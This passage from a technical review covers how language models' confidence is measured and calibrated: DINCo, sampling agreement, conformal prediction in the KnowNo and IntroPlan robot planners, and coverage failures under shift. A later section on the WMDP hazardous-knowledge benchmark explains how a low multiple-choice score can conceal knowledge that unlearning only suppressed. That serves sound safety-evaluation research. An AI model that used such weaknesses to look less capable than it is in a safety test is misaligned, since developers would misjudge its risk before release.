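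Their method, DINCo (short for "distractor-normalized coherence"), estimates this inflation and divides it out. It assumes that suggestibility multiplies a model's underlying confidence by a factor β, which is about the same for all competing answers to one question. If exactly one of those answers is true, the underlying confidences should add up to one. The reported confidences then add up to β, and dividing each one by this total recovers the underlying values.

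The full procedure is:

1. Generate a main answer and several rivals. Beam search, which tracks the most probable continuations in parallel, finds distinct rivals efficiently.
2. Ask about each answer in a separate prompt and record its P(True).
3. Give each rival two weights between 0 and 1. A small language-inference model, which estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another, supplies both.
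4. Divide the main answer's confidence by the weighted total.
5. Average the result with the main answer's share of a set of sampled answers.

Written out, with c₀ for the main answer's P(True) and cᵢ for each rival's:

total = max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢ × uᵢ × kᵢ)

DINCo = ½ × (c₀ ÷ total) + ½ × agreement

The weight u is lower for a rival answer that has the same meaning as others on the list, so two wordings of the same answer count about as much as one. The weight k is the estimated probability that the rival contradicts the main answer, so a paraphrase of the main answer adds almost nothing.

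For the two birth years, both weights are 1 and the total is 1.20, which lowers the confidence in 1980 from 0.60 to 0.50. If a third of the sampled answers also give 1980, averaging that share with 0.50 gives a final score of 0.42. If there were five contradictory years at 0.60 each instead of one, the total would be 3.60 and the confidence before averaging would be 0.17.

The "max" matters when every answer gets a low score. If 1980 gets 0.06 and 1990 gets 0.02, rescaling them to sum to 1, as is done with letter probabilities, would raise 1980's score to 0.75. DINCo divides by 1 instead, so the score stays at 0.06.

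In one case, Qwen3-8B was asked what a character in *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. It gave a confidence of 1.00 to "a gun", but also to a bomb and a stash of drugs, and 0.99 to a jar of pickles. The scores for all the candidates added up to 5.91, so dividing by the total cut the confidence in "a gun" to 0.17. The reference answer is "a machine gun". The model's certainty had little basis, but the correction also sharply lowered the score of an answer that was nearly right.

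### What the correction achieves

Wang and Stengel-Eskin used 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA. DINCo's average ECE was 0.077 lower than the best competing method's on TriviaQA and 0.092 lower on SimpleQA. The table shows ECE first and AUROC second for three of the models.

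| Score | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.409 / 0.617 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.149 / 0.819 | 0.263 / 0.800 | 0.098 / 0.773 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| P(True) divided by the total | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.105 / 0.662 |
| DINCo | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

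DINCo's best competitor on average was the probability of the whole answer, the simple score that multiple-choice recasting was meant to replace. This score does well here because the answers are short and have a standard form. On SimpleQA, nearly all of DINCo's advantage came from GPT-4.1, and whole-answer probability ranked answers slightly better for both models. On TriviaQA, DINCo improved AUROC by an average of 0.062, although whole-answer probability had a lower ECE for Qwen3-1.7B. In a further test on Qwen3-32B, DINCo cut the ECE of P(True) from 0.153 to 0.065 but left AUROC almost unchanged (0.862 and 0.863). These results therefore support using DINCo for calibration more strongly than for selective answering.

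Both halves of the formula contribute, because generating and checking provide different evidence. The answer that Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate had the highest P(True) on only 592 of 1,000 questions. Removing the weights lowered this model's AUROC from 0.879 to 0.810.

DINCo's budget of ten calls covers five rivals and five samples. Because each rival also needs a yes-or-no check, the method uses 32% more computation than ten samples. Taking 100 samples uses 7.6 times as much computation as DINCo and barely improves on ten. A version of DINCo that checks each rival in the conversation that produced it uses only 10% more computation than ten samples. Its ECE was similar, but its AUROC fell for all four models.

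Dividing each score by a total makes it depend again on which other candidates are included. If two right answers each get 0.90 and the inference model wrongly treats them as contradictory, both scores drop to 0.50, which is another form of probability dispersion. Most TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions have a single right answer, so these benchmarks barely test for this problem.

Asking about all the answers in one prompt can hide the inconsistency that DINCo uses as a warning, because the model can make its probabilities add up by simple arithmetic. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B gave incoherent probabilities when asked about events one at a time, and almost perfectly coherent ones when asked about the whole set together. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B for ten guesses with probabilities in one reply, AUROC was 0.604, compared with 0.817 for plain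 P(True).

### Agreement and stated confidence

Measuring confidence by agreement among free-form samples requires neither a list of options nor a yes-or-no question, so letters, positions and competing options can't distort the score. The main danger is that a model can repeat the same mistake across samples, which gives a wrong answer a high score.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found this problem in GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong 36% of the time when it did. These questions had lettered options, so some of the agreement could come from the models preferring certain positions.

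Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes even less compute. Stated confidence did worse than held-out agreement in most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, but Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception on two of the three benchmarks. On SimpleQA, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.203, compared with 0.345 for agreement.

The two methods work better together. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They averaged the share of samples that gave the majority answer with the mean confidence stated in those samples. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

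| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Both | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Both | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Combining both scores from two samples ranked answers better than using either score alone with eight. The combination takes little compute and doesn't require access to token probabilities, but Del and colleagues didn't measure calibration. Most of their tasks were multiple choice, so the result may not fully apply to open questions.

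DINCo without token probabilities calls for caution, because it did worse on SimpleQA than agreement alone. This version uses the percentages a model states for its main answer and for the rivals it lists in one reply. Its AUROC was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while agreement alone, which also needs no token probabilities, reached about 0.75 for both. Stated confidence seems to help most when it is informative by itself, and these two models' percentages contained little information on hard factual questions.

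The next table compares the methods. The calls include those that generate the answers, assuming four candidates for a list.

| Method | Calls per question | Access needed | What can still distort the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiple choice | 5 | Token probabilities | Order, letters, wording, rival answers |
| P(True) for one answer | 2 | Token probabilities | Wording, a lean towards "yes" or "no", suggestibility |
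| Full hybrid | 6 | Token probabilities | The same as P(True), plus the list's effect on the choice and on "none of the above" |
| DINCo | 10, plus a short check for each answer | Token probabilities for the stronger version | Choice of rivals, errors in the weights |
| Agreement | 10 to 50 | Text only | Repeated mistakes, several right answers, errors in grouping |
| Stated confidence | 1 or 2 | Text only | Wording, suggestibility, scores bunched near the top |

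None of these methods can reliably detect a false answer to which the model consistently gives high confidence. If a model gives 0.95 to a popular myth and 0.02 to each alternative, the total is close to one, so DINCo barely changes the score. The sampled answers will mostly agree too. Detecting this kind of error requires evidence from outside the model, such as a reference source or a set of questions with known answers.

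## Thresholds, guarantees and asking for help

A set of questions with known answers can show how often answers above a given score are wrong, though not which new answers are wrong. A system that acts when it is confident and otherwise abstains or asks a person needs this error rate, which the letter probability alone doesn't provide.

A system that acts only when the top letter probability is at least 0.85, for example, can still be wrong more than 15% of the times it acts, because the score may be poorly calibrated and can change with the order, wording and choice of candidates.

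The robot experiments in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) include a baseline that adds options to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a chosen level. The success rate can be far from that level. A level of 76% gave a success rate of 87% on kitchen tasks, and a level of 58% gave 76% on a sorting task. The rule was too cautious in both cases, but nobody could have known that without labelled examples. With an overconfident model, the success rate could fall below the chosen level.

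### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to choose the threshold, and it returns a set of options instead of a single answer. With 400 labelled cases and an error target of 15%, it works as follows:

1. Build 400 lists in exactly the way the system will build them in use, and have a person mark the right option on each.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the letter probability of the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option little probability.
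3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k, called q.
4. On a new list, keep every option with a letter probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person.

The rank depends on the number of cases, n, and the error target, ε:

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Here, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so q is the 341st smallest score.

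Suppose q is 0.68, which makes the threshold 0.32. In the original order of the question about Australia's capital, Canberra scored 0.55, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.10 and Perth 0.05. Only Canberra is above the threshold, so the system answers without asking for help.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same process as the 400 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the right option when that score falls within the first 341 places, which has a probability of 341 ÷ 401, or just over 85%. The share of cases where the set contains the right option is called coverage.

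This argument holds even if the letter probabilities are uncalibrated or make no sense, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the new one could be shuffled together without changing their statistical pattern.

The 85% is also an average over all the sets of 400 cases that someone might have collected. About one in a hundred of these sets would give actual coverage of 81% or less. Ren, Dixit and colleagues therefore use a stricter rank, which ensures at least 85% coverage for 99% of possible calibration sets. With 400 cases, that means using roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

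Conformal prediction works well on lettered exam questions when the calibration and test questions come from the same source. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, reached their 90% coverage target in all 16 MMLU subjects they tried with LLaMA-13B. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested many models on five tasks with the same target, and the lowest coverage was 89.56%.

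### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues, at Princeton and Google DeepMind, built this method into a robot planner called KnowNo. (They are a different team from Ren, Zhao and colleagues, who tested multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA.) For example, a person might tell the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when it sees both a metal bowl and a plastic one.

A language model writes four different possible actions. The script adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles all five. It then reads the probabilities of the letters A to E and keeps the options whose probabilities are above the threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot shows them to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the person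 supplies the action.

When a task takes several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the team calibrates on whole tasks. A task's score is the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step, so the guarantee covers the entire sequence.

The main model was PaLM-2L, a large Google model. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a success target of 75%. Over 50 trials, KnowNo's plans were right 76% of the time. It asked for help at least once in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps, compared with 72% of steps for the baseline that adds up probabilities. Without help, the plans were right 41% of the time.

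The next table shows results for a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

| Method and model | Right plan | Options in the set, on average | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L tuned to follow instructions | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |
| Added-up probabilities, PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |
| No help, PaLM-2L | 62% | – | 0% |

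The guarantee covers the plan but not its physical execution. The robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time, so KnowNo with PaLM-2L completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks.

The team also compared letter probabilities with the probability of each action's full text. In simulated tasks with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", letter probabilities gave sets of 2.17 options on average and required help in 79% of cases. Full-text probabilities gave sets of 4.06 options and required help in every case, even with length normalisation. This is good evidence for the multiple-choice step, because letter probabilities met the same coverage target with less help.

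### What a letter preference costs

GPT-3.5's results are the most informative in the table. The model strongly favoured options D and E over A and B, yet its plans were right as often as PaLM-2L's.

The letter preference did not reduce coverage, because the calibration lists were shuffled too. GPT-3.5 often gave a right action a low probability when it was listed as A or B, and the 400 labelled cases included those low probabilities. The threshold therefore had to be low enough to admit most of these right actions, which also let in more wrong ones. With more options in the set, the robot asked for help more often.

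It is less certain how much GPT-3.5's preference for certain option letters reduced efficiency. GPT-3.5 may also have been a weaker planner, and the team didn't repeat the test with the preference removed, so the 19-point difference in requests for help can't all be attributed to that preference.

A model can also have high coverage without being useful. If it gave all five options equal probabilities, every option would pass every time, so coverage would be perfect but the person would have to make every decision.

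### When the robot acts alone

The 85% target applies to all cases together, including those where a person chooses, so it doesn't measure how often the robot is right when it acts without asking. If the robot acts alone in 20% of cases, and the permitted failures (15% of all cases) all occur there, it is wrong in three out of four of those cases.

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) reran KnowNo on 200 kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5. KnowNo succeeded 83.0% of the time and asked for help in 74.5% of cases. When it didn't ask, its action was wrong or overconfident 58.8% of the time.

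They also built IntroPlan, which adds a reasoning step before the model chooses a letter. The model retrieves worked explanations of similar tasks, written by a model that had seen the valid options, and then explains which candidates fit the instruction. The table compares the two planners on 200 tasks with more safety hazards, such as choosing a tray that won't melt in the oven. All figures are percentages. The last row has no threshold or guarantee because the model just names the options it considers valid.

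| Planner | Success | Asked for help | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong or overconfident when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 27.3 |
| IntroPlan, GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 71.5 | 9.0 | 26.3 |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| IntroPlan, GPT-4 | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| IntroPlan without a threshold, GPT-4 | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

IntroPlan greatly reduced unnecessary questions at about the same success rate. The version without a threshold did best, so the guarantee considerably reduced performance. But that version's 96.5% is only a test result, and it doesn't guarantee a chosen success rate with another model or in another kitchen.

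In Kumar and colleagues' tests, sets with a single answer, where a system would act alone, contained the right one close to 90% of the time in most subjects, although the method doesn't guarantee this.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a different procedure for developers who want to limit the error rate among answered cases. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the calibration cases the model would answer and calculates a cautious upper bound on the true error rate. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the developer's limit. For a 10% limit at 95% confidence, a threshold needs at least 29 answered calibration cases, even if none of the answers are wrong.

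### When calibration and use differ

KnowNo's guarantee held despite GPT-3.5's preference for certain option letters because KnowNo shuffled the options both during calibration and in use. The guarantee no longer holds if the script changes after calibration.

At the same threshold of 0.32, the system answers correctly when Canberra is option A and scores 0.55. In the reverse order, Canberra is option D and scores 0.29, while Sydney scores 0.34. Only Sydney passes the threshold, so the system gives the wrong answer and doesn't ask for help.

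One such error is within the 15% allowance. But suppose the calibration script listed the most frequently sampled candidate first, so the right answer was usually option A, and a later version shuffles the list. Many right answers then move to letters with lower scores, but the threshold was set using the high scores at A. Coverage could fall far below 85% even though the model and the questions are the same.

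No published experiment seems to have calibrated on one option order and measured coverage on another. The closest test, in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026), changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The paper tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a coverage target of 90%. When measuring coverage, it ran every model with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings, but averaged 63.9% with other calibration settings and fell to 50.8% in the worst case.

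Temperature alone never changes which option ranks first, but it changes how high the scores are, which is enough to make a fixed threshold wrong. Reordering the options changes both the scores and the ranking, so it could plausibly make a threshold wrong too, though how wrong would depend on the model's preferences. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that the same kind of mismatch caused severe losses of coverage in some cases and slight losses, or even excess coverage, in others.

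One of their remedies is to calibrate separately under each setting and use the most lenient threshold. A developer could do the same with several option orders, but the sets would be larger, and the guarantee would cover only the kinds of order used in calibration.

Changes in wording can also break the guarantee, though Salem and colleagues found that recalibrating after a change of prompt could restore it. A change of subject can lower coverage too. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage was about 83% instead of 90%. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, which improved coverage on MMLU when the subject changed. This weighting might help less with reordered options, since the questions would look the same.

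Candidate generation can also change. If a new model writes the possible actions, it may leave out the right one more often, making "an option not listed here" the right choice in more cases. Models tend to give such options too little probability, and KnowNo's calibration accounts for this only at the rate seen in the 400 labelled cases.

A system doesn't necessarily ask for help more often when its coverage guarantee fails. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, a 2026 study of kidney-disease models, tested simpler statistical models on patients from a new source. Their coverage was 22% to 25%, against a target of 90%. One model returned a single answer for every patient, so a system built on it would never have asked for help, although about three quarters of its answers were wrong. Regularly checking coverage on newly labelled cases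 would reveal such a failure, but the size of the sets would not.

### An average can hide a bad case

Even when nothing changes, coverage is an average over cases. It can be high for one answer position and low for another.

Suppose every question had the same scores as the Canberra example and the script shuffled the options through all 24 orders. An 85% coverage target would put the threshold at about 0.28. The right answer would pass in 21 of the 24 orders, so coverage would be 87.5%. It would pass every time at A, B or C but only half the time at D. If right answers later fell at D more often, average coverage would drop. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the same weakness with diagnoses in place of letters, where the guarantee failed when the frequencies of the diagnoses changed.

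Coverage can differ greatly between classes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), a small language model judged whether sentences were acceptable English. When the target error rate was above 25%, the prediction sets never contained the right label for unacceptable sentences, but contained it more often than required for acceptable ones.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) calls Mondrian conformal prediction. With 400 cases spread evenly over five letters, each letter has 80 cases, and its threshold comes from the 69th smallest of their scores. In the Canberra example, this would give a threshold of about 0.55 for A and 0.23 for D. Canberra would still be the only option to pass in the original order. In the reverse order, both Canberra and Sydney would pass, so the system would ask for help instead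 of answering wrongly.

Setting a separate threshold for each answer letter doesn't protect rare, dangerous cases. If 5% of a robot's tasks are dangerous, it could fail all of them and still meet an overall target of 85%. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) warns that a method calibrated on the average may do systematically worse on the most safety-critical examples.

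Dangerous tasks can have their own threshold if someone can identify them in advance and collect enough of them. For a 1% error target, the rank formula needs at least 99 labelled dangerous cases. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of cases, so only the full list of options is guaranteed to meet the target.

Calibrating on smaller groups also makes a system more cautious. Salem and colleagues grouped questions by topic and difficulty, and compared a single threshold with a separate one for each group. When the mix of groups changed, the single threshold exceeded the error budget in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds prevented this on ARC-Challenge for two of the three models, but the share of questions those two answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of the two answered no questions and the other still exceeded the budget somewhat.

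Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each individual case. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, note that no method can achieve this exactly with a finite number of cases and no assumptions about the data. Their method focuses on cases where a classifier is confident but its prediction seems to conflict with similar examples. It generally improved coverage within subgroups of images, but they didn't test it on language models.

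### The person who answers

KnowNo's guarantee of task success relies on coverage and on the assumption that the person always picks the right option when it is in the set. Ren, Dixit and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation.

The assumption matters more for a biased model because it asks for help more often. If a person picks the wrong option in 5% of requests, a robot that asks in 67% of cases could lose up to 3.4 percentage points of success, and one that asks in 86% could lose up to 4.3. A loss of either size would bring the 87% success rate in the kitchen tests below the 85% target. A letter preference can reduce success after all, by making more decisions depend on a fallible person.

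The sets can also include unsafe options. In Liang and colleagues' tests with only safety-critical tasks, KnowNo with GPT-4 produced a set containing what the user wanted 83% of the time, close to its target, but 64% of its sets included an unsafe option. The 83% success rate doesn't account for the risk that a hurried user picks the first plausible item and gets an unsafe one.

### Later planners, question answering and medicine

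Later systems have mostly kept conformal prediction and replaced parts of the multiple-choice step. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a planner for teams of robots in which the model chooses only from valid actions, which prevents nonsensical candidates. The planner also makes a separate prediction set for each robot, so a user can see which robot needs help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps the lettered list and fine-tunes the model for use with conformal prediction.

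Option order matters more when planning takes several steps. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) found that its effect built up over successive steps. KnowNo scores a task by its least probable correct action, so in a long task, one correct action listed under a letter the model is biased against can lower the score of the whole sequence.

*Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) replaces letter probabilities with the share of repeated samples that chose each option. This works when a model's probabilities are unavailable, but a position preference remains if every sample uses the same option order. Ren, Dixit and colleagues tried a related score based on 20 prompts with different examples. Sometimes none of the 20 replies chose the right option, so that option scored zero and no useful threshold could include it.

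*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses the set as an intermediate step. It removes the options that fail the threshold, gives the rest new letters and asks the model again. If only C and D remain, they become A and B. The shorter list should make the question easier, but the coverage guarantee applies only to the first step, and the model may favor one of the new letters in its second answer.

*ConU* (2024) applies conformal prediction to open-ended answers instead of lettered options, which avoids letter preferences. Error rates stayed within the chosen limits for seven models on four sets of questions, two of them medical. However, a prediction set made from sampled answers can't contain a right answer that the model never produced.

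*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain from medical questions when they should. The researchers used exam and clinical reasoning questions, with 30% of the data for calibration. They added an option to abstain at a random position, and in some versions had GPT-4.1-mini remove details needed to find the answer. Adding the option generally enlarged the models' prediction sets more than removing the details did. The models' uncertainty therefore seems to depend more on which options are listed than on whether the question can be answered.

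Human reviewers then judged a sample of the questions with missing details and thought the model should have abstained on 77.6% of them. It abstained on only 13.2% of those. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time, which is no better than if it had abstained at random. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions and only seven abstentions, so the 71.4% figure is very uncertain. The low rate of abstention is clearer, since the model seems to have answered 33 of the 38 questions that the reviewers thought it should not have answered.

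The position of the options can also decide whether a model abstains. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated three options, one of which was to abstain, on questions about social bias. Position alone switched the model between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions, yet the overall abstention rate in a single fixed order was off by only 0.21 percentage points. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed nearly all of these changes.

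## Reading a model's dangerous knowledge and values from multiple-choice answers

Developers also use multiple-choice questions to test, for example, what a model knows about weapons or which of two actions it prefers in a moral dilemma. The results can influence whether a company releases the model. Option order and a model's preference for certain answer letters distort these tests too, and a test of values has no answer key that would reveal the error.

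### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced several thousand four-option questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing the most dangerous information would help attackers, so the questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

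Researchers use the WMDP benchmark to measure a model's hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning methods, which try to remove it. A successful method lowers the WMDP score without lowering scores on ordinary subjects. The results matter most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

Li, Pan and colleagues take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't take a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Errors that lower the score are therefore more worrying than errors that raise it, because they may help a dangerous model get released, while a score that is too high may delay a harmless one.

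### Answering without the question

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether removing documents about hazardous biology from the training text would stop them from learning it. They found that WMDP's 1,273 biology questions partly tested guessing, since always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guesses.

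They then showed three other models the options without the question. The models picked the right option 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 questions. If they had guessed randomly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20. One of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, probably hadn't memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended before WMDP came out.

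The researchers called these 405 items shortcut questions and removed them, leaving a "robust" set of 868. On this set, the three models' accuracy when the question was withheld works out at 27% to 34%, not far above chance.

They also made a "cloze" version, which shows the model only the question, without the options. The script computes the length-normalised probability of each of the four answers and picks the highest. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make sense only with the options visible, leaving 1,076. This version is closer to an open question, but the model still doesn't write its own answer.

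The table shows accuracy in per cent. The strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. The weak filter used a second check to restore some of those documents late in training.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
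| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | near chance |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |

For the four unfiltered models, removing the shortcut questions lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points, and hiding the options lowered it by 16 to 26. The format also changed how the models compared. Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered 6.9B model by eight points on the full benchmark but had no lead with the options hidden, and Tulu-3 overtook Llama. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, since the probability of a full answer depends on its wording as well as on the model's knowledge.

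The term "shortcut" is also a little misleading. The strong filter lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions but by only 9 on the robust ones. If the models had answered the shortcut questions using only cues like the length of the options, removing biology texts from their training shouldn't have lowered accuracy so much. A model that knows biology can sometimes tell that only one option is plausible, even without seeing the question. Excluding the shortcut questions therefore removes some evidence of real knowledge as well as guesses.

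### When a low score is misleading

A strong letter preference can hide a model's knowledge. Suppose that on every four-option question, a model gives the right option a content weight of 0.55 and each wrong option 0.15. It also gives the letter A a preference weight of 0.70 and each other letter 0.10. If each option's probability is proportional to the product of its two weights, the model always picks A. With right answers spread evenly over the letters, it scores 25%, the same as random guessing. Averaging each option's probability over the four rotations of the option order gives the right option 0.44 and each wrong option 0.19, so picking the option with the highest average gets every question right.

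An unlearning method could lower a model's score by disrupting how it picks answer letters while leaving its knowledge intact. Before taking a low score as evidence that the knowledge is gone, a developer can count how often the model chose each letter and repeat the test with the options rotated.

Unfamiliarity with the format could also lower a model's score. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 100,000 multiple-choice items, after removing any that matched their biology keywords. Accuracy on the robust questions rose by about two points for both models. The gap between them stayed near ten points, which is good evidence that the filtered model had less knowledge.

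In another experiment, the researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal states. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The scores of the circuit-broken models quickly recovered, while those of the filtered models did not. WikiText was very unlikely to have taught the missing facts, so the circuit-broken models must have still had much of the knowledge. A low score alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge, though the experiment doesn't show that a letter preference had hidden the knowledge here.

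Even when a model really lacks hazardous knowledge, that is only a partial safeguard. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on hazardous biology texts, but they could use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. A low score on questions without reference material is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do with a search tool.

### Averaging over the ways of asking

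Questions about values usually have no right answer, so researchers estimate how often a model prefers each option. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) set out an early method for this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. About half had an obvious answer, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and the rest were dilemmas.

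They asked about each scenario in six forms, made from three wordings and two orders. They sampled several replies to each form, matched each reply to one of the two actions, and averaged the results:

p(action) = Σ p(question form) × p(action | question form)

They gave the six forms equal weight, and note that other weights could lead to other conclusions.

The average can hide why a model seems undecided. Suppose one model picks each action half the time under all six forms, while another always picks the first action under three forms and the second under the other three. Both average 50%. Scherrer and colleagues distinguish such models by the average entropy within each form, which is 1 bit for the first model and 0 for the second, and by the consistency between forms, which is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. They found that some models were uncertain even about obvious cases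 because their answers depended on the wording. They warn that models like the second one, which are confident but inconsistent, are hard to interpret.

Without this averaging, a survey can mostly measure letter preference. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and read the probabilities of the answer letters. All the models had a substantial preference for "A", and those with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to give the same letter to every question. The preference remained when the researchers moved the label "A" elsewhere in the list, so position alone can't explain it.

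Averaging over different orders of the answers removed nearly all the apparent opinions of models trained only to predict text, leaving almost equal probabilities for every answer. Models tuned to follow instructions varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census results. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was closer to an even split on 19 of the 25 questions.

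This undermines some claims about whose views models represent. Santurkar and colleagues found that untuned models were most like people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' own answers were closest to an even split, so a model with no opinions would resemble them too. An even split is sensible for census questions, since a model has no sex or income, but the same pattern is harder to dismiss in surveys of political opinions and values, where it also appeared.

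### How recent surveys handle order

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presents every pair of options in both orders. In one of its tests, a model chooses between its own earlier free-form answer and an alternative from the dataset. Each comparison scores +1 if the model picks its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picks the alternative in both, and 0 if its choice changes with the order. The model's overall score is the average of all comparisons, including the zeros. If a model picks its own answer both times in 30 of 100 comparisons, picks the alternative both times in 10 and switches in 60, it scores 0.20. Excluding the 60 would raise the score to 0.50 and make the preference look much stronger.

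In this test, option order affected the choices of all 18 model setups with enough valid data. Ten favoured the first option, by up to 16 percentage points, and eight favoured the second, by up to 11. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also uses both orders and adds several rewordings and random labels, so that a preference for one letter can't build up over many questions.

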